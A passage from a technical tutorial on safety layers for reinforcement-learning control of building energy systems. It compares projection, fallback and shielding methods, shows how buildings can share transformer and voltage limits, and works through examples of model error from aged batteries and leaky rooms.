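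Before training, the policies propose random actions, so the scores in the first column reflect the layers rather than learning. SafeFallback starts high because most random proposals fail the check and the rule-based controller runs the site instead. The unprotected learner needed almost two and a half simulated years to match that starting score. But in the 2023 follow-up study, the rule-based controller alone scored 97.2% and SafeFallback reached 102.8% after training, so learning reduced the losses by only about 5% compared with the rules.

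The paper describes its constraints as hard, but the check allowed a mismatch of 15% of demand. Before training, OptLayer's mismatch was 15.6%, slightly over that limit, partly because it used simpler equations for the equipment. The mismatch is a total for a week-long test, so it can't show whether the site stayed within the tolerance at every step.

OptLayer did slightly better than SafeFallback after training. But in the pendulum and small-drone tests in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replacing unsafe actions worked best on average across five learning algorithms. Neither result settles which method is better for houses. If a building already has a reliable rule-based controller, SafeFallback is easier to build and inspect.

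### A layer that improves its own constraints

The follow-up study, *An adaptive safety layer with hard constraints for safe reinforcement learning* (Ceusters, Putratama and colleagues, 2023), combines the two approaches. Its method, OptLayerPolicy, makes small corrections by projection but switches to the rule-based controller when the nearest safe action is too far from the proposal, because such an action is unlikely to be a good choice. Before training, OptLayerPolicy scored 92.4%, compared with 86.1% for OptLayer. Researchers later tried OptLayerPolicy in a real house.

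A second version, GreyOptLayerPolicy, also learns to correct its constraints:

$$c(s,a) = \bar c(s,a) + \hat c(s,a).$$

Here $\bar c$ is the engineer's original equation, and $\hat c$ is a correction that neural networks learn from operating data. The layer refits the networks every week in the first month and every four weeks after that. Over two simulated years, the average error in predicted heat output fell from 3.64% to 1.14% of its range for the heat pump, and from 4.18% to 2.21% for the heat store. After ten simulated years of training, the policy scored 104.9%, compared with 103.4% for OptLayer.

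The hard guarantee applies only to the equations in the layer. The optimiser satisfies the current equations at every step, but the site still misses its heat balance by the amount of error in those equations. The method does not bound that error during or after learning.

GreyOptLayerPolicy used better equations than OptLayer, but its average heat mismatch was slightly worse, at 2.5% of the demand range compared with 2.3%. Supplying less heat saves money, so policies learn to run the site at the limit of what the layer allows and exploit any remaining error in its equations. Ceusters and colleagues suggest that OptLayer's cruder equations wrongly rejected more actions, and that the resulting penalties made its policy more cautious.

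Refitting the equations also carries a risk. The new version may permit actions that the old one blocked, and there is little data on those actions because they were blocked. A designer could test each new version on data that wasn't used to fit it, and keep the old version if the new one is worse near a limit. The extra computing time matters less, because GreyOptLayerPolicy took about two seconds per decision on a laptop processor, and at most ten, while each step lasted 15 minutes.

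### Separate shields for separate constraints

As devices and rules are added, a single check covering all of them becomes hard to write and inspect. *Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids* (Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each group of constraints its own shield, another name for a safety layer. The simulated microgrid in the paper supplies a village from a wind turbine, a battery and two fuel generators.

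The battery's shield keeps the charge between 10% and 90%, with an emergency reserve down to 5%. Each generator's shield enforces rules such as a three-minute warm-up and a minimum running time of 30 minutes. A higher shield coordinates the two generators, and the top shield keeps supply equal to demand. The policy chooses only the battery's power and whether to start or stop a generator.

The shields have to be nested because correcting one violation can cause another. Suppose a house can draw at most 5 kW, its heat pump uses 2.5 kW and its other loads use 3 kW. A plan to discharge the battery at 1 kW brings the draw down to 4.5 kW. If the battery's shield then blocks the discharge because the battery is at its minimum charge, the house draws 5.5 kW. The shield for the power limit must therefore simulate the battery shield's response before it approves the plan.

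Because a generator that is cooling down or warming up can be unavailable for up to eight minutes, the top shield also simulates the next nine minutes, with demand rising and wind power falling as fast as they ever have in the historical data. Its guarantee doesn't depend on a forecast, but it could fail if demand rose or wind power fell faster than in that data.

In tests covering 100 days, the shielded policy violated no constraints. It used 24% less fuel than a control rule from industry, with similar battery wear. A policy that chose random actions behind the same shields performed poorly.

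### Which action should the policy learn from?

When the layer corrects an action, the reward and next state result from the corrected action. The training software can record the proposed action (with or without a penalty), the corrected action, or both, as SafeFallback does.

The right choice depends on the learning algorithm. Off-policy algorithms, such as SAC and TD3, can learn from actions that another controller chose, so they can use the corrected action. On-policy algorithms, such as PPO and its multi-agent version MAPPO, assume that the current policy generated every recorded action. They improve the policy by estimating

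$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\Psi(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $\Psi$ measures how good the action turned out to be. The notation $a\sim\pi_\theta$ means that the policy itself produced $a$. A corrected action breaks this assumption.

Suppose the policy draws battery actions from a normal distribution with mean $\mu=-0.25$ and standard deviation $\sigma=0.10$, and the layer raises anything below −0.10 to −0.10. The gradient of the log-density with respect to the mean is $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$. This averages zero over the policy's own proposals, so if every action is equally good, training leaves the mean unchanged on average. But the layer raises 93% of the proposals, and if the software records the corrected actions as if the policy had drawn them, the gradient averages about 15. With $\Psi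 = 1$ for every action, training would then raise the mean, and with $\Psi = -1$ it would push the mean further below the limit, although no action is better than any other. Most algorithms subtract an average from $\Psi$, which removes the error in this simple case but not in general.

Recording the proposed action avoids this error but gives the policy less information. Every proposal below −0.10 leads to the same executed action and the same reward, so the policy can't learn that −0.15 is closer to safe than −0.90. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. It also occurs when a limit links two devices. In the earlier house, charging at 3 kW with the heat pump at 2.3 kW and charging at 2.7 kW with the heat pump at 2 kW are both corrected to charging at 2.35 kW with the heat pump at 1.65 kW.

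Their paper compares two ways of training with a projection. One treats the layer as part of the building, so the critic has to learn its effect from experience. The other treats it as the last step of the policy and calculates how the executed action changes with the proposed one. When a battery action is clipped, small changes to the proposed action don't change the executed one, so that action provides no training signal. With the shared limit on the battery and heat pump, there is a signal for how to split the power between them but none for the total power requested.

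Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable performance is the same whether the safety layer is treated as part of the building or as part of the policy. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the layer was part of the policy, but with suitable remedies that approach could match or beat the other. For a first building project, treating the layer as part of the building is simpler because it works with an unmodified learning algorithm.

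### Penalising corrections

A common remedy for aliasing is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. Markgraf and Althoff (2023), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Price-Based Demand Response*, tested this on five simulated houses whose electricity price rose with their total demand. Each house had its own safety layer, which planned to the end of the day and kept the room between 20 and 26 °C, the battery within its charge limits and the house's demand below 10 kW. The reward was

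$$r = -\left(\text{discomfort and battery wear} + \text{electricity cost} + \lVert a-\tilde a\rVert^2\right),$$

where $a$ is the proposed action and $\tilde a$ the corrected one. The table compares the best policies from six training runs. IPPO is the version of MAPPO without a central critic.

| Training | Corrections | Total household cost | Peak load (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, no penalty | 446 | 13,454 | 29.1 |
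| MAPPO, penalty | 48 | 13,088 | 20.9 |
| IPPO, no penalty | 408 | 13,348 | 26.4 |
| IPPO, penalty | 98 | 13,109 | 22.5 |

The penalty reduced corrections by 89% with MAPPO and 76% with IPPO. Costs fell by only 2 to 3%. The peak load fell by 28% with MAPPO and 15% with IPPO, even though no layer limited the houses' combined load. The experiment covered a single January day, so these gains may be larger or smaller in other weather.

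Nekoei and colleagues found the opposite in their microgrid. Penalising interventions by the top shield made the trained policy perform worse, because it became too cautious and kept the generators running longer. In theory, such a penalty needn't change the best policy, since a policy can get the same result without the penalty by proposing the corrected action itself. During training, however, policies explore by adding random variation to their actions, so a policy that operates close to a limit keeps incurring penalties by accident and may learn to stay further away than necessary.

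The results may also differ because some corrections are easier to predict. A house's policy can learn how far its battery is from full, but the microgrid's policy would have to learn when a nine-minute worst-case simulation will fail. A designer should train with and without the penalty, then compare cost and comfort as well as the number of corrections.

### Does a safety layer limit what the policy can learn?

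Oh and colleagues, whose definition of a safe action appeared earlier, prove that a perfect safety layer doesn't reduce the best long-run performance. A perfect layer always returns an action that keeps the system in the largest controlled invariant set, and never changes an action that already does so. If a policy trained with such a layer comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible total reward in the protected system, then running it through the same layer gives

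$$V^{exec}(s) \ge V^*(s) - \varepsilon$$

from every state $s$ in that set. Here $V^{exec}$ is the expected total reward of the policy and layer together, and $V^*$ is that of the best policy that never breaks a limit. The reason is simple. A perfect layer leaves every safe policy unchanged, so it can't exclude the best one, and it makes every other policy safe.

The theorem also shows that an algorithm guaranteed to find a good policy without the layer will find one with it. It doesn't establish how long that takes, and algorithms that use large neural networks often have no such guarantee even without the layer. Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot car. The car had no violations during training and performed at least as well as one trained without a layer when its layer simulated a safe stop before allowing each action. Some violations remained when the layer relied on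 a neural network's estimate of safety instead.

Buildings do not meet several of the theorem's conditions. Training must always start in the controlled invariant set, which is empty for a room whose heater is too small for the coldest weather. The building's behaviour and the reward must not change over time, but weather, occupancy and tariffs do. Adding the time, weather and price to the policy's inputs partly fixes this, but ageing equipment still changes the building's behaviour. Multi-agent training also breaks this condition, because each agent's environment changes as the others learn. In Markgraf and Althoff's experiment, for example, each house's electricity price depended on the changing policies of the other houses.

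The layer must also block no more than necessary. A barrier condition with $\gamma=0.5$ does not meet this requirement even with an exact model, because it rejects some safe actions, as in the earlier example of surplus solar energy. Robustness margins also reject some safe actions. The layer does meet the definition for a battery with an exact model and $\gamma=1$, so the theorem is most useful there. For room temperature, a real layer can only approximate the one the theorem describes.

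### Why the policy still needs the layer after training

The theorem covers the policy and layer together, so it guarantees nothing about the policy alone. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) makes the same point about training with shields in general. A battery policy might learn to propose full discharge whenever the evening price is high, because the layer always stops the battery at 0.20. Without the layer, the same proposal would drain the battery until its management system disconnected it.

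*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) measured this effect in simulated teams of robots. A policy trained with a barrier-function layer collided in 98% of test episodes once the researchers removed the layer. They give two reasons. The layer hid the consequences of unsafe proposals, so the critic overestimated their value, and it prevented near-collisions, so the training data contained few examples of how to escape from them. In a building, the training data would similarly lack examples of batteries below their charge floor or rooms below 18 °C.

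They address this by learning only from executed actions and training the policy to copy the layer's corrections in artificial near-collision states. In 1,800 test episodes without a layer, policies that used only local observations had no collisions. Policies that observed the whole scene collided in up to 8.3% of episodes.

Gadipudi and colleagues also calculate how far such a policy could cross a limit. If the policy approaches the limit at most $\bar\nu$ faster than the continuous barrier condition $\dot h \ge -\alpha h$ allows, then h never falls below $-\bar\nu/\alpha$. The result applies to systems whose state changes in proportion to the action, as a battery's charge does in the simple model. With $\alpha = 0.5$ per hour and an excess of at most 0.01 of capacity per hour, the battery would go at most 0.02 of capacity past its limit. But the excess has to stay that small in every state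 the battery reaches, and testing a sample of states can't prove that it will.

Training the policy to copy the layer's corrections therefore gives a building useful extra protection, but it does not justify removing the layer. If the layer fails or needs maintenance, the building should switch to its standard controller rather than run the learned policy without the layer.

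## Enforcing a limit that several buildings share

Suppose a transformer rated at 30 kW serves three buildings, A, B and C. In the same step, each building's policy proposes to draw 12 kW. Each building's own connection can carry up to 14 kW, so each building's safety layer allows the action, and the transformer carries 36 kW, 20% above its rating. A layer that checks each building's battery separately, like the one in STEMS by Zhang and colleagues, can't detect this overload.

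Suppose three buildings share a 30 kW limit and each proposes to draw 12 kW. Giving every safety layer the limit isn't enough, because the power available to one building depends on what the others are about to draw. If each layer subtracts the other two proposals, it calculates that 30 − 24 = 6 kW is left and cuts its building to 6 kW. The group then draws 18 kW and leaves 12 kW unused. If each layer instead subtracts the 8 kW last metered at each of the other two buildings, it calculates that 14 kW is left. No layer cuts its building's draw, so the group draws 36 kW, which is 6 kW over the limit.

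Relying on old meter readings can also make the load swing. In the next step, each safety layer reads 12 kW for each of the other buildings and cuts its own building to 6 kW. One step later, it reads 6 kW for each of them and allows its own building 12 kW again. The load alternates between 36 and 18 kW, so it exceeds the limit every other step even though its average, 27 kW, is below the limit.

### A joint correction

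*Deadline-Aware Electric Vehicles Charging with Distribution Transformer Overload Mitigation* (2026) writes a transformer limit as

$$L + \sum_i p_i \le P^{max},$$

where $L$ is the load that nobody controls, $p_i$ is the adjustable power of building or charger $i$, and $P^{max}$ is the rating. In the example, $L$ is zero for now. A joint projection finds the loads nearest to all three proposals that satisfy this limit. It cuts each building by the same amount, here (36 − 30)/3 = 2 kW, so each draws 10 kW and the group uses the full capacity.

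If the proposals were 14, 12 and 10 kW, the projection would allow 12, 10 and 8 kW. Scaling all proposals by the same factor would instead allow 11.7, 10 and 8.3 kW. Neither rule takes into account who needs the power. If A needs 12 kW to keep an ill occupant's home at 18 °C, the designer has to add that minimum as a constraint, and B and C then get 9 kW each.

There are several ways to reach a joint decision, and they differ in what they need from the communication network:

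| Method | Loads in the example | Messages in each step | Effect of a lost message | Who bears the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central program | 10, 10 and 10 kW | Proposals to the centre, caps back to the buildings | A building may follow an outdated cap | Depends on the program's objective |
| Fixed shares | 10, 10 and 10 kW | None | None | Any building that wants more than its share |
| Taking turns | 12, 12 and 6 kW | A running total, passed along | The next building has to assume the worst | The last building in the order |
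| Prices | 10, 10 and 10 kW, after many rounds | Loads and prices, many times | Buildings respond to an old price | Buildings that can cut most cheaply |
| Balancing battery | 12, 12 and 12 kW, less 6 kW from the battery | Total load to the battery | The battery supplies the wrong amount | Whoever pays for the battery |

### One central program

A central program gives the most direct guarantee. Sajedi-Hosseini, Fujisawa and colleagues (2026), in *Power Setpoint Tracking for Large-Scale EV Charging*, simulated 20 car chargers behind a 42 kW transformer that also serves households. They trained a policy with an overload penalty that increased whenever overloads occurred during training. This policy overloaded the transformer on 0.6% of test days, compared with 49% for a standard rule that charges cars in rotation. They state that a policy trained this way offers no guarantee for any single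 interval.

They also tested a central correction, which scales down all charging commands to fit the capacity that the households leave free. It ensures that

$$\text{load} \le \max\{(1-m)P^{max},\, L\},$$

where $m$ is an optional margin. With this correction there were no overloads at all, even under the simple rotation rule. It cost the learned policy 0.035% of the energy delivered and the rotation rule 1.9%. The guarantee therefore comes from the correction and holds whatever the policy proposes.

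The correction depends on an accurate value of $L$ for the coming interval, which the simulator supplied. If household load rises by 3 kW after the last reading, the transformer may be overloaded by up to 3 kW unless the margin covers the increase. Delays in other data matter less to the correction than to the policy. Without the correction, a 15-minute delay in the chargers' data raised the share of overloaded days from 0.6% to 22.6%. The correction doesn't use those data because it counts every charger's command, whether or not a car is plugged in.

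A lost message can cause the buildings to exceed their shared limit. Suppose the caps are 14, 14 and 2 kW, and the program changes them all to 10 kW because C now needs more. If the message to A gets lost, A may keep drawing 14 kW while the others draw 10 kW each, for a total of 34 kW. The program can prevent this by raising C's cap only as A and B confirm their reductions. If only B has confirmed, C gets 6 kW. A building that loses contact can then safely keep its last cap as long as the rating and the uncontrolled load stay the same. Because either may change, each cap should expire after a set time, and the building should then fall back to a small share that all the buildings agreed on in advance.

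A central program also rewards policies for inflating their proposals. If A's policy proposes 14 kW instead of 12, the joint projection leaves A with 11.3 kW and the others with 9.3 kW each. A policy trained on its own building's comfort could learn to do this. The penalty on corrections described earlier discourages it, because a larger proposal leads to a larger correction.

Computing a joint set of safe actions is easier within one building. Saberi, Zhang and Dong (2024), in *A Multi-Agent Deep Constrained Q-Learning Method for Smart Building Energy Management*, computed one for all of a building's appliances during training. For a group of buildings, there are soon too many combinations of actions to list, as with masking, but projection doesn't require listing them.

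### Fixed shares and taking turns

Buildings don't need to communicate if each has a fixed share of the limit. If three buildings each draw at most 10 kW, their total never exceeds 30 kW. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a similar method for learned policies in general, in which designers split a central shield into one shield per agent so that the agents' independent choices are safe in combination.

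Fixed shares can leave capacity unused. If A's demand is 14 kW and B and C need 4 kW each, the shared limit could cover all three, but the fixed share holds A to 10 kW and leaves 12 kW unused. Shares that change with the time of day or the season reduce this waste, provided all the buildings switch at the same moment.

Taking turns uses the capacity fully. A commits to 12 kW, B takes 12 of the remaining 18 kW, and C gets the last 6. Rotating the order gives each building an average of 10 kW over three steps, though 6 kW in a single step may be too little for a cold building. Each building also has to wait for the previous one's message, so at one second per building, a round takes three seconds for three buildings but five minutes for 300.

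*Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (2026) also makes one agent responsible for each shared constraint. Its proof requires that agent to estimate its neighbours' actions conservatively. If C hears nothing from A and B, it must therefore assume 14 kW for each, the most their connections can carry, and limit itself to 2 kW. If it instead assumed 8 kW from the last meter reading, the load would return to 36 kW.

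### Prices

Buildings can also reach the joint solution without revealing their reasons for wanting power. A coordinator announces a price $\lambda$ for using the transformer, each building chooses the load that suits it best at that price, and the coordinator raises the price while the total is too high. If each building in the example minimises $(p_i-12)^2+\lambda p_i$, then

$$p_i = 12-\frac{\lambda}{2}, \qquad \lambda_{new} = \lambda + 0.4\left(\sum_i p_i-30\right).$$

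When the price starts at zero, the total load falls from 36.0 kW to 32.4, 31.0 and then 30.4 kW. It gets closer to the 30 kW limit in every round but never reaches it. If the buildings must act after two price changes, the transformer is still overloaded by 1 kW.

At the final price of 4, each building draws 10 kW. A building with a higher cost for cuts keeps more power. If a cut costs A three times as much as it costs each of the others, A draws 11.1 kW and the others draw 9.4 kW each.

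Most distributed methods likewise satisfy a shared limit only in the long run, according to *Distributed Constraint-coupled Resource Allocation* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). *Collaborative Altruistic Safety in Coupled Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves the same kind of convergence for a safety filter that agents solve by exchanging messages, and suggests exchanging them faster than the agents act. Robots may have only milliseconds for this, but buildings with a 15-minute step have time for 900 rounds of messages at one per second. In the example, the excess is below 1 watt after ten rounds. A margin of 0.1 kW would cover that excess, as long as the messages keep arriving.

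Wu and colleagues remove the overload during the negotiation as well. Each building starts with a budget, here 10 kW, and neighbouring buildings trade parts of their budgets. If A gains 1.5 kW, B loses 1.5 kW, so the budgets still add up to 30 kW whenever the negotiation stops. In every round, each building corrects its load with a discrete barrier condition that keeps the load within the building's current budget. Neighbours exchange prices, trades and budget errors, but not their cost functions.

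The proof assumes that the communication network connects all the buildings, directly or through others, and that both sides of each trade use the same numbers. If A records the 1.5 kW before B gives it up, the budgets add up to 31.5 kW. By keeping a small reserve, the method can restore the limit after a disturbance within a calculable number of rounds, if no new disturbance occurs in that time. A larger reserve speeds up recovery but leaves the allocation further from the cheapest one. The researchers tested the method on 14 computing tasks sharing a processor budget. Their first simulation set $\gamma$ to 0.2, below the theorem's required minimum of 0.5.

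### A balancing device that absorbs the remainder

The buildings can also act independently if another device corrects the total. *CommonPower* (Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff, 2024), a Python tool for simulating safe control of power systems, works this way. Each coalition (a group of buildings under joint control) first chooses its actions without considering the network that connects it to the others. The grid operator then uses balancing assets, such as a gas turbine, to make the whole system satisfy the network constraints. The user decides how to divide the cost among the coalitions.

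According to the CommonPower tutorial, independent decisions are very unlikely to satisfy the network constraints, so decentralised simulations always include at least one balancing asset. If a single controller runs everything, it handles all the constraints in one problem and no balancing asset is necessary.

In the transformer example, a battery on the buildings' side of the transformer could supply the extra 6 kW. No building would have to cut its load, but the guarantee lasts only as long as the stored energy. A battery with 8 kWh of usable charge is empty after 80 minutes, and the transformer then carries 36 kW again. The buildings still need another method, such as fixed shares, for when the battery runs low. If communication fails, the battery can still respond to a meter at the transformer, because it doesn't need data from the buildings.

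CommonPower's guarantee is weaker for the network than for individual buildings. Its safety layers keep each building within its own limits across a range of possible disturbances, but to save computing time, Eichelbeck and colleagues enforce the network constraints only for the forecast values. If the buildings draw 2 kW more than forecast, the planned 6 kW from the battery is not enough.

### Barrier functions from multi-robot research

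Much of the theory on shared safety limits comes from robots that must not collide. Cai and colleagues, whose patrol robots appeared earlier, gave each robot its own layer partly because communication delays can make a central one unworkable. Each robot limits the speed at which it approaches another:

$$\text{closing speed} \le \sqrt{2a\,(d-d_s)}.$$

$d$ is the distance between the robots, $d_s$ the minimum safe distance and $a$ the available braking. If the other robot cooperates, $a$ is the sum of both robots' maximum braking. For an obstacle, it is only the robot's own maximum braking. Two equal robots that cooperate can approach each other 41% faster, but they may collide if one fails to brake.

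*Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (2025) does not assume that agents cooperate. Each agent chooses an action that is safe even if all the others act as badly as possible. If one agent can find such an action, the whole group satisfies the condition. In the example, A could guarantee the limit alone, but only by drawing no more than 30 − 28 = 2 kW.

Cooperating agents can split a shared condition instead. Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, write it as $b+\sum_i G_iu_i \ge 0$, where $u_i$ is agent $i$'s action, $G_i$ is the effect of that action on the condition and $b$ collects everything else. Each agent then enforces

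$$\theta_i b + G_iu_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i\theta_i=1.$$

The agents' conditions add up to the shared condition, so any split is safe if every agent can meet its part. For the transformer, $b=30$, $G_i=-1$ and $u_i=p_i$, so each building's condition is $p_i \le 30\,\theta_i$. Setting $\theta_i = 1/3$ gives each building the fixed share of 10 kW.

How the limit is split determines whether every agent can keep to its share. Suppose loads that the controllers can't adjust already use 11 kW in A, 4 kW in B and 6 kW in C. The total of 21 kW is safe, but A can't keep to an equal share of 10 kW. Sah and Keshavan choose the split that maximizes the smallest margin. Here the shares are 14, 7 and 9 kW, which leaves each building 3 kW to spare.

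In simulations of 6 to 12 vehicles with different capabilities, equal splits left at least one vehicle with no safe action in 51% of control steps, and 118 of 160 runs broke the safe distance. The optimised split reduced these figures to 6.2% and 24 runs. A central filter had no safe action in 5.6% of steps. The optimised split still needs a central program to collect every vehicle's state and broadcast the shares, so it saves less communication than readers might expect from a method called "decentralised".

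Graph-based methods need less information because each robot considers only its neighbours. In *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) trained policies for robots that observe only what is within a fixed radius. The method learns the barrier function together with the policy and does not need a model of how the robots move. The robots were safe in nearly 100% of simulated cases. However, the barrier condition is imposed during training and no layer corrects the actions afterwards, so this safety rate is a test result rather than a guarantee for each step.

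Under a transformer limit, every building on the feeder, the cable that supplies the street, is a neighbour of every other, because a kilowatt at the far end of the street loads the transformer as much as a kilowatt next door. Small neighbourhoods work for robots only because a distant robot can't cause a collision in the next step. Checking buildings in pairs can also miss a violation. Any two buildings in the example draw 24 kW together, which is within the limit, but all three draw 36 kW, which exceeds it. Sah and Keshavan's split still applies, because it allows any number of agents in one constraint.

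Robots also tend to change position gradually, whereas an oven can add 3 kW to a building's load at once. A safety layer that protects a shared transformer therefore has to leave a margin for such jumps or measure the load often enough that an overload lasts only seconds.

In related work, *Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2026) lets an agent's violations of its own limit grow temporarily to help another agent, as long as a measure for the whole network keeps falling. On a street, a house at 21 °C could drop slightly below its comfort band so that a neighbour at 16 °C gets more heating power. The designer would still need to set a minimum temperature for each house.

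### Loads that nobody controls

Splitting a limit among buildings can fail if some of them don't take part. Suppose four buildings on a transformer share a 30 kW limit, and one has no controller. An equal split allows each building 7.5 kW, but if the uncontrolled building draws 9 kW and the others use their full shares, the total is 31.5 kW. To stay within the limit, the three controlled buildings have to share the remaining 21 kW.

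*Distributed Safety Critical Control among Uncontrollable Agents Using Reconstructed Control Barrier Functions* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a method for enforcing safety when some agents, such as pedestrians and human drivers, cannot be controlled. The controlled agents estimate every agent's state by exchanging information, then adjust the barrier function to allow for errors in these estimates. The communication network must connect all controlled agents, at least one of them must observe each uncontrolled agent, and all of them must know the current value of the barrier function. For a transformer, that value is the spare capacity, which a single meter can measure and broadcast without identifying which building is using the power.

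If the uncontrolled load alone reaches 32 kW, no setting of the adjustable loads can meet the 30 kW limit. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues' correction then sets all charging to zero, but the transformer still carries 32 kW. Batteries that can discharge 2 kW would bring the load back to 30 kW.

The designer has to decide in advance whether to cut heating in this situation. Heat pumps are adjustable, but switching them all off on a cold night could take homes below 18 °C. An overload of 2 kW produces about 14% more heat in the windings, and Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues note that loading guides permit short, moderate overloads, depending on how hot the transformer already is. For an hour or two, tolerating 32 kW may well do less harm than cutting the heating. A load close to blowing the fuse is more serious, because a blown fuse would cut the heating in every home. The group therefore needs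 one limit at the transformer's rating, which it may exceed briefly, and a higher one below the point where the fuse blows, which takes priority over comfort.

### Voltage limits

Voltage is harder to keep within limits than transformer load because the effect of a kilowatt depends on where a building draws it. Voltage drops along a cable as current flows through it, so buildings at the far end receive the lowest voltage. European network operators commonly aim to stay within 10% of 230 volts, so the lower limit is 207 volts.

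Suppose A, B and C lie along one cable at equal distances, with A nearest the transformer. To a good approximation, the voltage at C is

$$V_C = 230 - 0.4\,p_A - 0.8\,p_B - 1.2\,p_C,$$

with loads in kilowatts. A kilowatt at C matters three times as much as one at A because it travels through three times as much cable. If each building draws 10 kW, the transformer is exactly at its rating, but the voltage at C is 206 volts, which is too low. The nearest loads that satisfy both limits are about 11.0 kW for A, 9.9 kW for B and 8.9 kW for C. C bears the largest cut only because of where it is, so the designer may want to compensate its occupants or weight the correction differently.

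Each building can measure its own voltage and respond locally. But when each draws 10 kW, A measures 218 volts and B 210, so neither reduces its load. C alone has to cut, to about 9.2 kW. This works without communication and is a useful fallback, but the same building always has to make the cut.

A joint correction requires the network's layout, the resistance of each cable and the loads of all the buildings. The exact equations are nonlinear and include reactive power, which flows back and forth without delivering energy but still affects voltage. The linear formula above leaves out both complications. CommonPower's built-in network models cover the balance of active power and DC power flow, a simplified calculation. DC power flow treats the size of the voltage as constant, so it can't be used to check a voltage limit, and users would have to add their own model to do that.

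Learned policies can reduce voltage violations without such a model. *Safe Decentralized Operation of EV Virtual Power Plant with Limited Network Visibility* (2026) trained policies for charging stations that observe only part of the network, using a penalty that adapts during training. In simulation, these policies led to about 45% fewer voltage violations than other multi-agent methods, but did not eliminate them.

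If the operator has a reliable network model, it can do the calculation centrally and send each building a cap, such as the 11.0, 9.9 and 8.9 kW above. These caps remain safe if a building draws less, because lower loads raise the voltage at C. On a sunny afternoon, however, solar panels feeding power into the cable may push the voltage above its upper limit of 253 volts, and a building that cuts its load then makes the violation worse. The operator therefore has to send a minimum load or a limit on solar export as well as a cap on consumption.

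## When the real building differs from the model

A safety layer's guarantee applies to the building that its equations describe. Real buildings drift away from those equations as batteries age, new families move in and winters turn out colder than the designer assumed. Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between the conditions of training or calibration and those of operation. Its effect on the guarantee depends on what has changed:

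| What has changed | Example | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The building or its equipment | The battery has aged, or the heat pump delivers less heat than it used to | An action can pass the check and still break a limit |
| Outside influences, beyond the assumed range | A heatwave, a power cut or new occupants | The guarantee no longer applies, and there may be no safe action |
| The policy's inputs | Weather or prices unlike those in training | None if the layer's model is still accurate, but cost and comfort may suffer |
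| The states the policy encounters, because of the layer's corrections | A room that the layer has preheated | None, but the policy may respond badly |

### An aged battery

Suppose a battery with a nominal capacity of 10 kWh is at a charge of 0.20 and must not go below 0.10. With $\gamma = 1$, the layer permits a discharge of

$$(0.20-0.10)\times 10 = 1 \text{ kWh}.$$

The result depends on the real battery:

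| Real battery | Energy taken from the cells | Charge afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the model | 1 kWh | 0.100 |
| Capacity has faded to 8 kWh | 1 kWh | 0.075 |
| Discharge is 90% efficient | 1.11 kWh | 0.089 |
| Both | 1.11 kWh | 0.061 |

None of these charge levels would damage the cells, but 6.1% is close to the 5% at which some battery management systems disconnect the pack.

Of the two errors, only lost capacity can push the battery past its limit during charging. Suppose the battery is at 0.80 with a maximum of 0.90, so the layer permits 1 kWh of charging. The faded battery ends at 0.925, above its limit. If charging is 90% efficient and the model ignores this, only 0.9 kWh reaches the cells and the battery ends at 0.89. Lost capacity is therefore a risk at both limits, while ignored losses are a risk only at the lower one.

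Measuring the charge at every step stops the error from building up. Once the faded battery reaches 0.075, the layer reads that value and blocks further discharge. More frequent checks also make the overshoot smaller. At 3 kW, the battery delivers 0.05 kWh in a minute, so a layer that checks every minute would let the faded battery go only about 0.001 past its limit.

A smaller $\gamma$ helps too, because this error is proportional to the energy that the layer permits. If the policy always uses its full allowance, the distance to the limit changes by

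$$h_{k+1} = \left(1-\gamma\,\frac{E_{model}}{E_{real}}\right)h_k,$$

where $E_{model}$ and $E_{real}$ are the two capacities. With 10 and 8 kWh, $h$ stays positive or zero for any $\gamma$ up to 0.8. With $\gamma=0.5$, the layer permits 0.5 kWh and the faded battery ends at 0.1375.

All of this assumes that the charge reading is correct. If the BMS counts the energy flowing out and still divides by 10 kWh, it reports 0.10 when the true charge is 0.075, and the layer cannot detect the breach. The error grows during a long discharge, and an 8 kWh battery that starts full is empty when the BMS reports 0.20. Neither frequent checks nor a smaller $\gamma$ can correct this. The BMS has to update its capacity figure, for example by measuring how much energy the battery delivers between full and nearly empty.

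### A room that loses more heat than expected

The earlier example room has a thermal resistance of 5 K/kW, a heat capacity of 4 kWh/K and a heater that delivers at most 5 kW. Suppose the real resistance is only 4 K/kW because a window no longer closes properly. When it is 0 °C outside, the layer calculates that 4 kW will hold the room at its 20 °C limit, but the room now needs 5 kW. With only 4 kW, the room cools to 19.76 °C after an hour.

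The layer then measures 19.76 °C and raises the heat to about 4.9 kW, which according to its model will bring the room back to 20 °C. In reality, this only keeps the room from cooling further, so it stays about a quarter of a degree below its limit for as long as the model is wrong. Without new measurements, the heater would have continued at 4 kW and the room would eventually have cooled to 16 °C.

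The error matters more on colder nights. In the original room, full heating could hold 20 °C down to −5 °C outside. With the leaky window, it can do so only down to 0 °C. A failing heat pump that delivers 4 kW instead of 5 has the same effect in the original room. In both cases, the equipment can no longer keep the room inside a controlled invariant set calculated for nights down to −5 °C. Better insulation makes a minimum temperature easier to hold, but the room may then overheat on a sunny day when the old model predicts that it won't.

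### A safety layer on real batteries

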